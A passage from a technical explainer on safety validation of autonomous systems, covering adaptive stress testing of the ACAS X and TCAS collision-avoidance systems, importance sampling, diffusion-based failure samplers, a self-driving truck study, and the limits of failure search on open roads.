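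The tests took place earlier, on prototypes that the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied as compiled software. A failure was a near mid-air collision, as defined by the aircraft rule's 500- and 100-foot limits. Every aircraft carried the same system and had perfect sensors. Pilots always obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and any later one after three.

The search could vary how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. It could also vary their turns and airspeed changes when they were following one, since the instructions concern only vertical movement. A statistical model of real air traffic gave the likelihood of each choice.

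In the first test, *Adaptive Stress Testing* ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions for two aircraft. The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of those positions. In the second test, three aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre. With 1,000 simulations per starting position, the search found failures from 25 of 100 positions.

These percentages are not failure rates, because the testers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a failure and the search was designed to cause one. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, so those can't be counted as safe.

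Four of the failures show what the search turned up:

| Aircraft | What went wrong | Time of failure | Probability density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | They crossed in altitude after one pilot received an instruction but before the pilot reacted | 36 s | 5.3 × 10^−18 |
| 2 | One turned unusually fast while the other descended unusually fast | 48 s | 6.5 × 10^−17 |
| 3 | All three received conflicting messages and followed the same vertical speed | 38 s | 5.8 × 10^−7 |
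| 3 | One was caught between an aircraft below and another coming down from above | 39 s | 1.0 × 10^−16 |

The third failure is the most useful to a designer. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, using messages to settle which one climbs and which descends. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from two others, it normally stays level and they fly around it. Here all three received conflicting messages, so none of them moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew this could happen, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. This failure's probability density was nearly six billion times that of the other three-aircraft failure in the table, which may have had no good solution.

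A density of 5.8 × 10^−7 is only a relative measure, used to compare one sequence of disturbances with another under the same model. It doesn't mean that the failure occurs about once in two million flights.

Given the same computing time on a laptop, the tree search found more failures as the time limit increased, while random sampling directly from the traffic model found none at any limit tested.

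### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

An airline or regulator replacing one system with another may care most about failures that the new system would introduce. *Differential* adaptive stress testing looks for runs in which one system fails and the other doesn't. It runs two simulators, one for each system, with the same seeds. The reward includes the usual bonus or miss-distance penalty for the first system and reverses the sign of both for the second, which favors runs where the first system fails and the aircraft stay far apart under the second. The reward also includes the sum of the log-likelihoods from both simulators.

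A tester could instead search for failures of ACAS X alone and replay each one with TCAS, but TCAS might also fail in many of them.

The testers searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction, with 3,000 simulations per encounter, and kept the ten best runs from each:

| | Failing runs, out of 27,000 | Encounters they came from, out of 2,700 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't | 28 | 10 |
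| TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't | 39 | 22 |

Comparing the number of encounters is probably fairer, since several of the ten best runs from one encounter may be nearly the same. Both counts are small and depend on how well the search worked, so they are weak evidence about which system is safer. Ordinary simulation provides much better evidence. In almost six million simulated encounters, there were about 218 near mid-air collisions per million with TCAS and 174 per million with ACAS X.

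The differential search is more useful for showing where each system is weak. In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second towards another that was flying nearly level. In the same encounter, TCAS prevented the collision by warning both pilots earlier. ACAS X tends to warn later because its designers wanted fewer unnecessary alarms, but later warnings can fail to prevent collisions like this one.

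In one of the TCAS failures, two aircraft met almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its first instructions just as they crossed in altitude, so obeying brought them back together. It then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft had already crossed again before the pilots responded. The aircraft crossed a third time and nearly collided. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not change them.

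*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that these results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X. The testers judged that all the cases in which only ACAS X failed would be rare in operation. *Policy Validation* describes this use of the most likely failure more generally. Engineers replay the failure, and if it seems extremely implausible, they can have more confidence in the system. If it doesn't, they may have to redesign the system or decide not to deploy it.

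That reasoning is incomplete even when the search has found the true maximum. The maximum limits the density of each individual failure, but many unlikely failures can add up to a substantial risk. In the braking example, the chance of a crash from all possible combinations of errors is about 0.08%, which can't be calculated from the density of the most likely crash alone.

### When the disturbance model is wrong

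The most likely failure is only as realistic as the model that ranks it. Suppose the car's distance sensor is usually accurate but sometimes badly wrong. A *Cauchy distribution*, which is also bell-shaped but makes large errors far more common, might then describe it better than a normal one. With the constant dropped again, the log density of each error e becomes −ln(1 + e²):

| Errors | Log density, normal model | Log density, Cauchy model |
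|---|---|---|
| One error of 10, nine of 0 | −50 | −4.6 |
| Ten errors of 1 | −5 | −6.9 |

The ranking reverses, so an engineer who trusted the normal model would work on small errors that add up, while one who trusted the Cauchy model would look for ways to reject a single wild reading. Ordinary driving data may not show which model is right, because the answer depends on errors that rarely occur.

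The assumption of independence also matters. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because fog affected all ten readings, ten errors of 1 would have a log density of about −0.55 relative to a run without errors, instead of −5. Their density would be more than half that of the error-free run, instead of less than a hundredth.

Aviation has unusually good data on disturbances. Katz and colleagues describe traffic models built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. For new types of aircraft there may be too little data, and modellers then have to rely on expert judgement.

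Even the ACAS X tests used an imperfect model. In some failures, a pilot moved sharply against an instruction during the five-second delay and then obeyed it. Real pilots don't normally do this, but the simulated pilots continued what they had intended to do until the delay ended. In other failures, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing*, these failures are even rarer than the model implied, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out. The search also took each starting position as given, and in one failure the testers weren't sure that the aircraft could ever have reached theirs.

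The best reply is to check how much the answer depends on the model. A tester who has recorded the disturbances in each failure can rescore them under a second plausible model without running more simulations. If the order changes, as it does in the table above, the data don't support calling either failure the most likely. But rescoring can't find new failures that are more likely under the second model, so a full check requires repeating the search with that model.

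A rough model of how likely different disturbances are can still be better than none. A falsifier has no such model, so it treats every failure within the permitted range as equally worth finding. Even a rough model would rule out a failure that requires ten 5-metre errors from a sensor normally accurate to within 1 metre.

### Why the choice of units can change the answer

A probability density is a probability per unit of something, such as per metre, so its value depends on the unit. When all runs have the same number of steps, the unit doesn't affect which failure ranks as most likely, because changing it multiplies every run's density by the same factor. But a run usually ends as soon as a failure occurs, so the density of a run that fails later is a product of more terms, and changing the unit can change the ranking.

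The first two ACAS X failures in the earlier table show how much the choice of units could matter. The failure at 48 seconds has a density about 12 times that of the failure at 36 seconds. If the model's disturbances include a vertical speed in feet per second, converting it to feet per minute would divide the density by 60 at every one-second step. The longer run has 12 more steps, so its density would fall by an extra factor of 60^12, about 2 × 10^21, and the shorter run would rank as the more likely.

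The choice of unit can also bias the search towards early or late failures. In the braking example, with errors in metres and the normalising constant included, even a perfect reading lowers the log density by about 0.9, so lengthening a run lowers its total. With errors in kilometres, a perfect reading raises the log density by about 6, so the program could increase the total by making the run longer.

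The tester can fix this by dividing each density by the highest density possible at that step, which is what dropping the constant did in the braking example. The disturbance with the highest density then scores zero, whatever the unit.

The remedy doesn't work when the tester changes the scale itself, for example by using the logarithm of a time instead of the time. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb before stepping out, and a car will hit the pedestrian if the wait is at most 2 seconds or at least 10. The median wait is 5 seconds, and the logarithm of the wait follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8.

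| | Wait of 2 seconds | Wait of 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Density per second | 3.8 times as high | |
| Density per unit of log time | | 1.3 times as high |
| Chance of a wait this short or this long | 13% | 19% |

Both densities correctly describe the same pedestrian, but they give different most likely failures because the density at a single point depends on the scale. The probabilities in the last row are the same on either scale, since each covers a range of waits rather than one exact value. A tester comparing two kinds of failure should therefore compare their probabilities. The single most likely failure is still a reasonable example to show an engineer, as long as the tester chose the scale in advance for a physical reason.

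### When the search stops at a local optimum

The search may also settle on a failure that isn't the most likely one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* acknowledges this as a weakness. In the braking example, suppose a program has found the crash with one error of 10 and looks for a more likely crash by changing one error at a time. Reducing the large error prevents the crash, and increasing any other error makes the crash less likely. The program is stuck at a log density of −50, although reducing the large error to 9 and raising another to 1 at the same time would improve it to −41.

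A search can find failures in a real system without finding the most likely ones. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) found that adaptive stress testing could easily make a self-driving truck crash, but that it used much less likely disturbances than another method did.

One response is to find a failure first and then search for a more likely version of it. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, a Stanford thesis, does this with the *backward algorithm*, which starts near the end of a known failing run, learns a better way to finish it, then repeats this from earlier and earlier points. The thesis found that the algorithm could often make failures from any reinforcement learning method more likely. It also used Go-Explore, a tree search, to find failures without a miss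 distance or similar guide in cases where Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning found none.

The kind of tree search used on ACAS X approaches the best answer as the number of simulations grows without limit, but this guarantees little about the result after 2,000 simulations. Running several methods from different starting points helps. If they all find the same failure, there is more reason to think it is the most likely one.

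Under the given disturbance model, the most likely failure is at least as likely as any failure the search has found. If engineers already consider one of those failures too likely to accept, they have reason to change the system without waiting for the search to find a more likely one.

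## How likely is failure overall, and what do typical failures look like?

Before deploying a car, an engineer needs to know how often it will crash as well as what its single most likely crash looks like. The *failure probability* is

P = ∫ 1[f(x) ∉ ψ] p(x) dx,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the run violates the specification and 0 if it doesn't. The integral adds up the density of every disturbance sequence that causes a failure, and the most likely failure is only one of them.

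The earlier example car, which brakes on the average of ten distance readings, crashes when their errors add up to 10 metres or more. Its most likely crash has ten errors of exactly 1 metre. A hypothetical second car that crashes only when all ten errors are between 1 and 1.1 metres has the same most likely crash, with the same probability density. But the first car crashes with a probability of about 0.00078, and the second with a probability of about 4 × 10^−17.

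The figure for the first car comes from the sum of the errors. The sum of ten independent normal errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16. A sum of 10 is therefore 3.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the sum gets that high in about one run in 1,280.

### What a typical crash looks like

The *failure distribution* is the disturbance model restricted to the disturbance sequences that cause failure. Its density is p(x)/P for those sequences and zero for all others. Sampling from it produces failures in the same proportions as they would occur in operation.

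In the most likely crash, the squares of the errors add up to 10. To find the average for all crashes, write S for the sum of the errors and split the total into two parts:

e₁² + … + e₁₀² = S²/10 + (the squared deviations of the errors from their own average).

For normal errors the two parts are independent. Whether a run crashes depends only on S, so the squared deviations add up to 9 on average in crashes, as they do in all runs. In a crash, S is usually only slightly above 10, and S²/10 averages about 11.9. The squared errors in a crash therefore add up to about 21 on average, about twice the total for the most likely crash.

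A typical crash has errors scattered around 1.1 metres, and about one in eight of them is negative, meaning the truck seems closer than it is. Any particular scattered sequence has a lower density than ten errors of 1 metre, but there are so many of them that together they account for nearly all crashes. The squared errors add up to less than 11 in fewer than one crash in 1,700. A safety check that looked for ten nearly identical errors would therefore miss almost every crash.

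### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

The simplest way to estimate P is *Monte Carlo* simulation. The tester draws n disturbance sequences from the disturbance model, simulates them all, and counts the fraction that fail. The standard error of this estimate, relative to P, is

√((1 − P) / (nP)).

A relative standard error of 10% requires n = 100 × (1 − P)/P runs, which is about 128,000 for the braking car. When failures are rare, that many runs will produce about 100 failures on average.

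Monte Carlo needs no robustness value, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how many numbers describe a disturbance, but the number of runs it needs grows in inverse proportion to the probability of failure. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulated lunar lander that missed its landing pad with a probability of about 5.6 × 10^−7. Collecting 1,000 failures took 2 billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

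### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulations and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws disturbances from a different distribution q, known as the *proposal*, and gives each failing run a weight of p(x)/q(x). The correction works because multiplying and dividing by q leaves the integral unchanged:

P = ∫ 1[f(x) ∉ ψ] (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx.

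The right-hand side is the average of 1[…] × p(x)/q(x) when x is drawn from q. A tester can therefore estimate P by simulating n draws from q, adding up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the failures, and dividing by n. This works as long as q is positive wherever a failure is possible.

For the braking car, a natural choice is to raise the mean of each error from 0 to 1. About half of the runs then crash. The ratio of the two densities simplifies to e^(5 − S), where S is the sum of the errors, so a crash with a sum of 11 has a weight of about 0.0025 and one with a sum of 13 has a weight of about 0.0003. Suppose four runs have sums of 7, 9, 11 and 13. The first two don't crash and count as zero, so the estimate is (0.0025 + 0.0003)/4, or about 0.0007. An estimate from four runs would rarely be this close to the true value, but a relative standard error of 10% takes only about 360 runs, compared with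 128,000 when sampling from the original distribution.

The best possible proposal is the failure distribution. If q(x) = p(x)/P for every failing x, each run fails and has weight P, so a single simulation gives P without error. We can't use this proposal directly, because writing it down requires knowing P and the full set of failures. But the closer q is to the failure distribution, the better it works both for estimating the failure probability and for sampling typical failures, so the two problems are nearly the same.

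A falsifier's results can help in choosing the proposal distribution q. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino train a policy to cause failures, much as adaptive stress testing does, and build q from that policy.

### How a bad proposal hides risk

A poor choice of q can make a system look far safer than it is. Suppose a tester raises the mean of each error to 3 instead of 1. Almost every run then crashes, but the sums cluster around 30, and crashes that severe have tiny weights. Most of the risk comes from sums just above 10, which this proposal almost never produces. After 1,000 runs, the estimate would usually be around one in a billion, while the true figure is about one in 1,280.

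Missing a whole type of failure is harder to notice. If the car also crashed when the errors added up to −10 or less, because it braked so early that the vehicle behind hit it, the failure probability would double to about 0.0016. But a proposal with means of 1 would produce a sum of −10 or less only about once in 8 billion runs, so the estimate would stay near 0.00078. The standard error that the tester calculates from the runs would still be about 10%, because the sample would almost certainly contain none of these rear-end crashes.

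DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends a *defensive mixture*, which draws some test runs from the targeted proposal and the rest from the ordinary disturbance model. If a tenth of the runs come from the ordinary model, q is never less than a tenth of p, so no weight can exceed 10. This prevents a single run from dominating the estimate, but the tester could still miss some types of failure. In the example, only about one run in 12,800 would be a crash from braking too early.

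### Robustness thresholds as stepping stones

The proposal for the braking car was easy to choose because the car's failures are easy to describe. For a black box, the tester has to find q from simulations and may not have seen any failures. Two standard methods use robustness to find q in stages.

The *cross-entropy method* starts with a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions with adjustable means. It draws a batch of runs, keeps those with the lowest robustness, and fits the distribution's parameters to them, weighting each run by p/q because it was drawn from the current proposal q rather than from p. It repeats these steps, lowering the robustness threshold for keeping runs each time, until the threshold reaches the failure level.

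In the braking car example, the method selects the lowest-scoring tenth of each batch and adjusts only the means. In the first batch, the cutoff is a sum of about 4.1, and the runs beyond it have an average error of 0.55. With 0.55 as the mean for the second batch, the cutoff moves to about 9.6 and the fitted mean rises to 1.05. More than half of the runs in the third batch crash, and fitting to those crashes gives a mean of 1.09. The method can then use this distribution as the proposal for importance sampling. It found a good proposal in three batches, although the first probably contained few crashes or none.

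The cross-entropy method's weakness is that it can only fit distributions from the family chosen for it. A mixture of two normal distributions can represent two clusters of failures, but not a curved or scattered set. In Delecki and colleagues' lunar lander experiment, the method used such a mixture and found no failures.

*Multilevel splitting* doesn't need a family of distributions. It begins with a set of runs from the disturbance model. At each stage, it discards the runs with the highest robustness, those above a threshold, and replaces them with copies of the survivors. It then randomly changes the copies, accepting changes in a way that keeps the runs distributed according to p restricted to robustness below the threshold. The estimate of P is the product of the fractions that survive each stage.

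If a tenth of the braking runs survive each stage, the thresholds are sums of about 4.1, 7.4 and 9.8. About 78% of the runs beyond 9.8 also reach 10, which gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.00078.

The method therefore estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of fairly common ones. It works less well when a disturbance consists of hundreds of numbers, because most random changes then either do very little or raise the robustness above the threshold. Delecki and colleagues report that black-box methods of this kind perform poorly on such problems. Both methods also need robustness to fall gradually, because a plateau provides no intermediate thresholds.

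### Estimating from passes and failures alone

Some systems give only a yes-or-no result, such as a program that either finds a runway in a camera image or doesn't. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) handles this case by training a Gaussian process to predict how likely the system is to fail on each untested input.

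Each round of their method simulates three new inputs. The first is where the prediction is most uncertain, to look for unknown failures. The second is near the predicted boundary between passing and failing. The method draws the third from the predicted failure region, with probability proportional to how likely each input is in operation. At first, the choice of the first two also favours likely inputs, but this preference fades so that the search eventually covers the whole input range.

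All three are useful. With 90 runs on a problem with two separate failure regions, choosing only boundary points gave an estimate off by 94%, while using all three reduced the error to below 4%.

Researchers tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The inputs were the aircraft's angle of approach and its distance from the runway, and a flight simulator produced the images. The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 images that the testing method chose, but its estimated failure probability was only 0.0058, so plain Monte Carlo would have found about six failures in 999 runs. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs.

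The program computes the final estimate from the Gaussian process, not from the network itself. It evaluates the Gaussian process's predictions on a grid of 500 by 500 inputs and adds up the probabilities of the inputs predicted to fail. The estimate would therefore omit any failure region that the 999 runs missed. On three test problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1% of the truth. The grid works for two inputs, but a similar one for the braking car's ten errors would have about 10^27 points. Moss and colleagues suggest other proposals for larger problems and point out that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed probabilities of the inputs.

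### Diffusion models that generate failures

A *diffusion model* is a neural network best known for generating images. During training, a program adds random noise to examples in many small steps, and the network learns to reverse those steps. It can then turn noise into a new example. Diffusion models can represent much more complicated distributions than a few bell curves can, so researchers have begun to train them on disturbances that cause failures.

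Delecki and colleagues call their version *diffusion-based failure sampling*, or DiFS. It starts with 10,000 runs from the disturbance model and trains the network to generate disturbances with a given target robustness. It then generates disturbances with targets between the current threshold and failure, simulates them, and lowers the threshold, usually to the median robustness of the new runs. The next round of training uses only runs below the threshold. The threshold moves toward failure in stages, as before, but the family of distributions is more flexible.

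They compare the generated failures with 1,000 real ones from Monte Carlo, using three measures:

- The *failure rate* is the fraction of generated disturbances that cause a failure.
- *Density* measures how closely the generated failures resemble common real ones. Each real failure has a neighbourhood that reaches to its fifth-nearest real neighbour, and density counts how many neighbourhoods a generated failure falls into on average, scaled so that a perfect sampler would score about 1. It can be higher.
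- *Coverage* is the fraction of those neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure.

A sampler that repeated one common failure 1,000 times could have a perfect failure rate and a high density, but its coverage would be close to zero. These are the results for the two largest problems, the lunar lander and an F-16's system for avoiding the ground:

| System | Method | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
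|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander (400 numbers) | DiFS | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0 | – | – |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16 (1,200 numbers) | DiFS | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

Adaptive stress testing crashed the lander more often than DiFS did, but it kept finding nearly the same crash. Low coverage is expected of a method designed to find a single most likely failure. Its low density is more informative, because it means that even the failures it found were unlike most real ones, just as ten errors of exactly 1 are unlike most of the braking car's crashes.

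The generated failures also showed what usually goes wrong. The lander's failures fell into two groups. In each, a roughly constant error in the observed position and angle made the lander drift to one side. As with the braking car, the failures came from many modest errors in the same direction.

DiFS generates failures but doesn't calculate their total probability. A tester could in principle use its network as a proposal for importance sampling, but this requires the density q(x) of each generated sequence, which is harder to compute for a diffusion model than for a normal distribution.

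### Failures at an intersection

DiFS assumes that every run starts in the same situation. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction by also giving the network the starting positions and speeds. In their simulation, a self-driving car enters an intersection from the south while another vehicle arrives from one of four directions. The disturbances are errors in the car's 23 measurements of the other vehicle's position and speed. They ran about 770 million Monte Carlo simulations over three weeks to collect real failures for comparison.

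| Other vehicle comes from | Failure probability | Diffusion: failure rate | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: failure rate | Cross-entropy: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 × 10^−6 | 21% | 0.80 | 0% | – |
| West | 2.2 × 10^−5 | 0.9% | 0.43 | 0.7% | 0.24 |
| East | 9.3 × 10^−5 | 1.6% | 0.78 | 1.4% | 0.38 |
| North | 7.6 × 10^−4 | 0.5% | 0.90 | 1.3% | 0.48 |

The diffusion model was most useful where failures were rarest. It caused collisions almost 150,000 times as often as plain Monte Carlo in the south, but only about six times as often in the north, after 90 hours of training. A tester could have collected plenty of failures from the north by ordinary simulation. The cross-entropy method had a higher failure rate there, but it concentrated on fewer kinds of collision.

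In a follow-up study, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) had a car sample possible collisions as it drove and plan a path away from them. They trained a faster network to imitate the original in one step instead of 1,000, which cut the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28. In 130,000 simulations, the car crashed 11 times, compared with 29 for the original controller. However, the faster network's samples were much less varied in the north, where coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20.

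### DiffTilt

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, use a diffusion model to find a first failure quickly. They train it once on random pairs of inputs and the runs they produce, and then reuse it for any requirement on the same system. To steer it towards failures, they *tilt* its distribution p by a score S that is higher for runs closer to failing:

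p_β(z) ∝ p(z) × e^(β·S(z)),

where z is an input together with its run, and β sets the strength of the tilt. The earlier proposal for the braking car is an example. Multiplying the density of a normal error e by e^(β·e) raises its mean from 0 to β, so using the sum of the errors as the score, with β = 1, gives exactly the distribution that cut 128,000 runs to 360.

They prove four propositions about tilting:

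1. If a failure requires both a rare input, with probability δ, and a rare run given that input, with probability ε, then sampling one after the other takes about 1/(δε) attempts. With δ = 1/1,000 and ε = 1/100, this is 100,000.
2. Of all distributions whose average score is at least as high as the tilted one's, the tilted one is closest to the original. The measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare distributions.
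3. Tilting raises the failure probability exactly when the average of e^(β·S) is higher for failing runs than for passing ones. If every failing run scores at least m above every passing run, the new failure probability is at least 1/(1 + ((1 − P)/P) × e^(−βm)). With P = 0.00078 and βm = 10, that is about 94%.
4. If the input completely determines the run, tilting pairs of inputs and runs is equivalent to tilting the inputs alone.

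A separate theorem replaces the strict gap in the third proposition with a weaker condition. If failing runs are at least as likely as passing runs to score above any given level, tilting with a positive β never lowers the failure probability.

The fourth proposition limits the importance of the first. In the reported tests, the input determines the run, so no second rare event has to occur, and a good search over inputs has the same target. The remaining advantage is practical, because the trained networks supply gradients that a black-box simulator doesn't. The guarantees also concern failures under the learned model, which may differ from the real system. However, every failure that DiffTilt reports also occurs in the simulator, because the program reruns the input there.

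With 4,000 training simulations, DiffTilt violated the five-car requirement CCx in all ten searches. Excluding training, it took 10 to 18 simulations on average, compared with 110.5 for FReaK. FReaK's averages for all six five-car requirements add up to about 350 simulations, far fewer than the 4,000 DiffTilt needed for training. The training would reduce the total number of simulations only with many more requirements or much harder ones.

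DiffTilt never found a violation of AT1 or of the requirements on first and fourth gear. For the gear requirements, this was because of the plateau described earlier. DiffTilt did much better at steering a truck with a trailer into a target position, where reaching the target counted as the "failure". It succeeded in all ten searches in each of six settings, while FReaK succeeded in only one to three searches in three of them. Part of this advantage came from a more informative score, which measured progress towards the target throughout the run. FReaK can't use this score. DiffTilt stops at its first failure, so it estimates neither the failure probability nor the failure distribution.

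### A commercial self-driving truck

Researchers had tried most of these methods only on simple driving programs until July 2026, when Warner and colleagues, from Stanford and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, applied adaptive stress testing and DiFS to a commercial trucking system. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the disturbances are errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors are normally distributed and grow with distance. At 50 metres, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. These figures are an upper limit that the sensors are supposed to meet, and the team did not measure real sensor noise.

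| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log density of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both search methods had 1,000 training runs before these tests, so the comparison with 2,000 Monte Carlo runs is closer than it appears in the table. Each collision cost about 2 cents of computing with adaptive stress testing, compared with 52 cents with DiFS. But the DiFS collisions were more varied and much more likely under the noise model.

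The team did not weight the collisions by p/q, so the study gives no failure probability. Monte Carlo found no failures in 2,000 runs, but a truck that crashed on average once in 1,000 runs would have about a 14% chance of passing them all. Without any failures from Monte Carlo, the team also couldn't calculate density or coverage. Failure samplers are most needed for systems that rarely fail, but checking them on those systems takes an impractical number of Monte Carlo runs.

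DiFS caused nine collisions in its 300 test runs. In four of them, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The other five were failures of the planning software, since braking could still have prevented them. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding.

To find what the failures had in common, the team applied *principal component analysis* to 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. This method describes each sequence of errors as the average sequence plus varying amounts of a few basic patterns. The sideways errors were similar across collisions. The errors along the road varied more, and three patterns accounted for only about 40% of their variation. Grouping the results gave three kinds of failure. The team turned each group back into a single sequence of errors, which they call an *eigenfailure*.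 Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

The eigenfailures also showed that adaptive stress testing added an unnecessary error to the right before the leftward error that was necessary for the collision. An engineer who took the whole sequence as a diagnosis would look for a sensor fault that swings from right to left, when the leftward error is enough. All 300 collisions came from this method, which produced less varied failures than DiFS, so the three groups may reflect how the method causes crashes more than how the truck would typically crash. Analyzing failures from DiFS would be a better guide, but about 3% of runs ended in a collision, so collecting 300 would take nearly 10,000 simulations.

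## Why does finding a failure prove little in an open environment?

In four of the nine collisions that DiFS caused for the commercial truck, the truck could not have braked hard enough, and even a much better truck would have crashed. Failures like these are easy to find in an *open environment*, such as public roads, where nobody can list or bound the possible situations in advance. A strong enough search there will nearly always find some failure, whether or not the vehicle is safe.

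### The argument

The reasoning goes like this:

1. Whether a car crashes depends partly on other road users, the weather and sensor noise.
2. Nothing guarantees that these stay within limits the car can handle.
3. So for every car, however good, some combination of them leads to a crash.
4. A strong enough search finds such a combination.
5. The search therefore succeeds about as often on safe cars as on unsafe ones, and its success is weak evidence about which kind of car the tester has.

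*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) illustrates the problem with a car surrounded by other cars on a highway. Whatever the car does, it cannot ensure that the others won't hit it. Cars end up in this position on any highway with more than two lanes, so they could avoid it only by "staying in the parking lot".

Even a stopped car can fail a test if the specification counts every contact as a failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, searched for failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. In all 25 failures found by the ordinary version of their search, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

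A "safe" car therefore has to mean something weaker than one that never crashes, such as a car that crashes rarely enough or never causes a crash. Aviation regulators already accept a weaker standard, since they require TCAS, the older aircraft collision avoidance system, even though it doesn't eliminate the risk of a mid-air collision. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts that risk by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carries it.

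Bayes' rule shows how little a failure changes the odds. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a car is safe, and the search finds a failure in 99% of safe cars and 100% of unsafe ones. (These numbers are invented.) After a failure, the probability that the car is safe is

(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 1.00 × 0.5) ≈ 0.497.

The search may have taken weeks, and the tester's opinion has moved by a quarter of a percentage point.

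The conclusion depends heavily on how often the search succeeds on safe cars. A tester can lower that number by adding a *filter*, a rule that decides which failures count. Here are some more invented figures, with the same 50% starting point:

| Search | Finds a failure in safe cars | Finds a failure in unsafe cars | Probability that the car is safe, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99% | 100% | 0.497 |
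| A good filter | 10% | 80% | 0.11 |
| A much stricter filter | 1% | 8% | 0.11 |

A failure that passes either filter is good evidence that the car is unsafe. The evidence is no stronger when the failure passes the stricter filter, but that filter misses 92% of the unsafe cars, compared with 20% for the other. So the tester has to check which real defects a filter misses, as well as whether it removes meaningless failures.

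Finding a failure proves little when the search can choose almost any disturbance and run long enough to find a bad one. A failure is stronger evidence that the car is unsafe if it appears within a few hundred runs drawn from a realistic disturbance model, because a safe car would rarely fail so soon. The details of a failure may also be much more informative than the fact that one exists.

### Closed contracts

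Some systems have what could be called a *closed contract*. The parties agree on a range for every input, and the requirement must hold for all inputs in those ranges. A pump controller might have to keep the pressure below a limit for any supply voltage between 11 and 14 volts. If a search finds that 11.3 volts sends the pressure over the limit, the controller has broken the contract, no matter how rarely the supply drops to that voltage.

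A controller that satisfies the contract never fails in a search. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the controller satisfies it is therefore zero after one genuine counterexample, whatever the tester believed before.

Parts of driving can have a closed contract too. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, described below, never collide with the car in front. The proof covers movement along the road but not lane changes, and it assumes limits on how the cars behave, including how hard the car in front brakes. If that car brakes within its limit and a car built to these rules still hits it, something is wrong with the car built to the rules or with the proof. A collision doesn't violate the contract if the car in front brakes harder than its limit.

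A contract like this makes failures decisive by excluding some situations, but those situations can still occur on the road. The value of meeting the contract therefore depends on which situations it excludes.

### Restricting the disturbances

The simplest filter limits what the search may do. For instance, pedestrians may not run faster than real people can, and sensor errors may not exceed the manufacturer's specifications. Corso and colleagues mention a stricter version in their survey, which penalises disturbances that break a set of rules, so that other simulated drivers obey traffic laws.

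Limits of this kind remove the most absurd failures but not all the unavoidable ones, since a pedestrian can walk into a stopped car at an ordinary pace. They also exclude some important failures, because real drivers often break traffic laws. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, says its cars regularly meet vehicles running red lights. A search that simulates only drivers who stop at red lights would never test that situation.

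*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* similarly objects to simplified scenarios, because reducing the number of other road users, or the range of their actions, may remove the complexity that rare but important failures depend on.

A likelihood threshold seems more principled. The tester counts a failure only if

f(x) ∉ ψ and p(x) ≥ τ,

where τ is the lowest density that the tester considers realistic. For the car that crashes when its ten distance errors add up to 10 metres, a threshold of −10 on the log density would accept the crash from ten errors of 1 metre, which scores −5. It would reject the crash from a single error of 10 metres, which scores −50.

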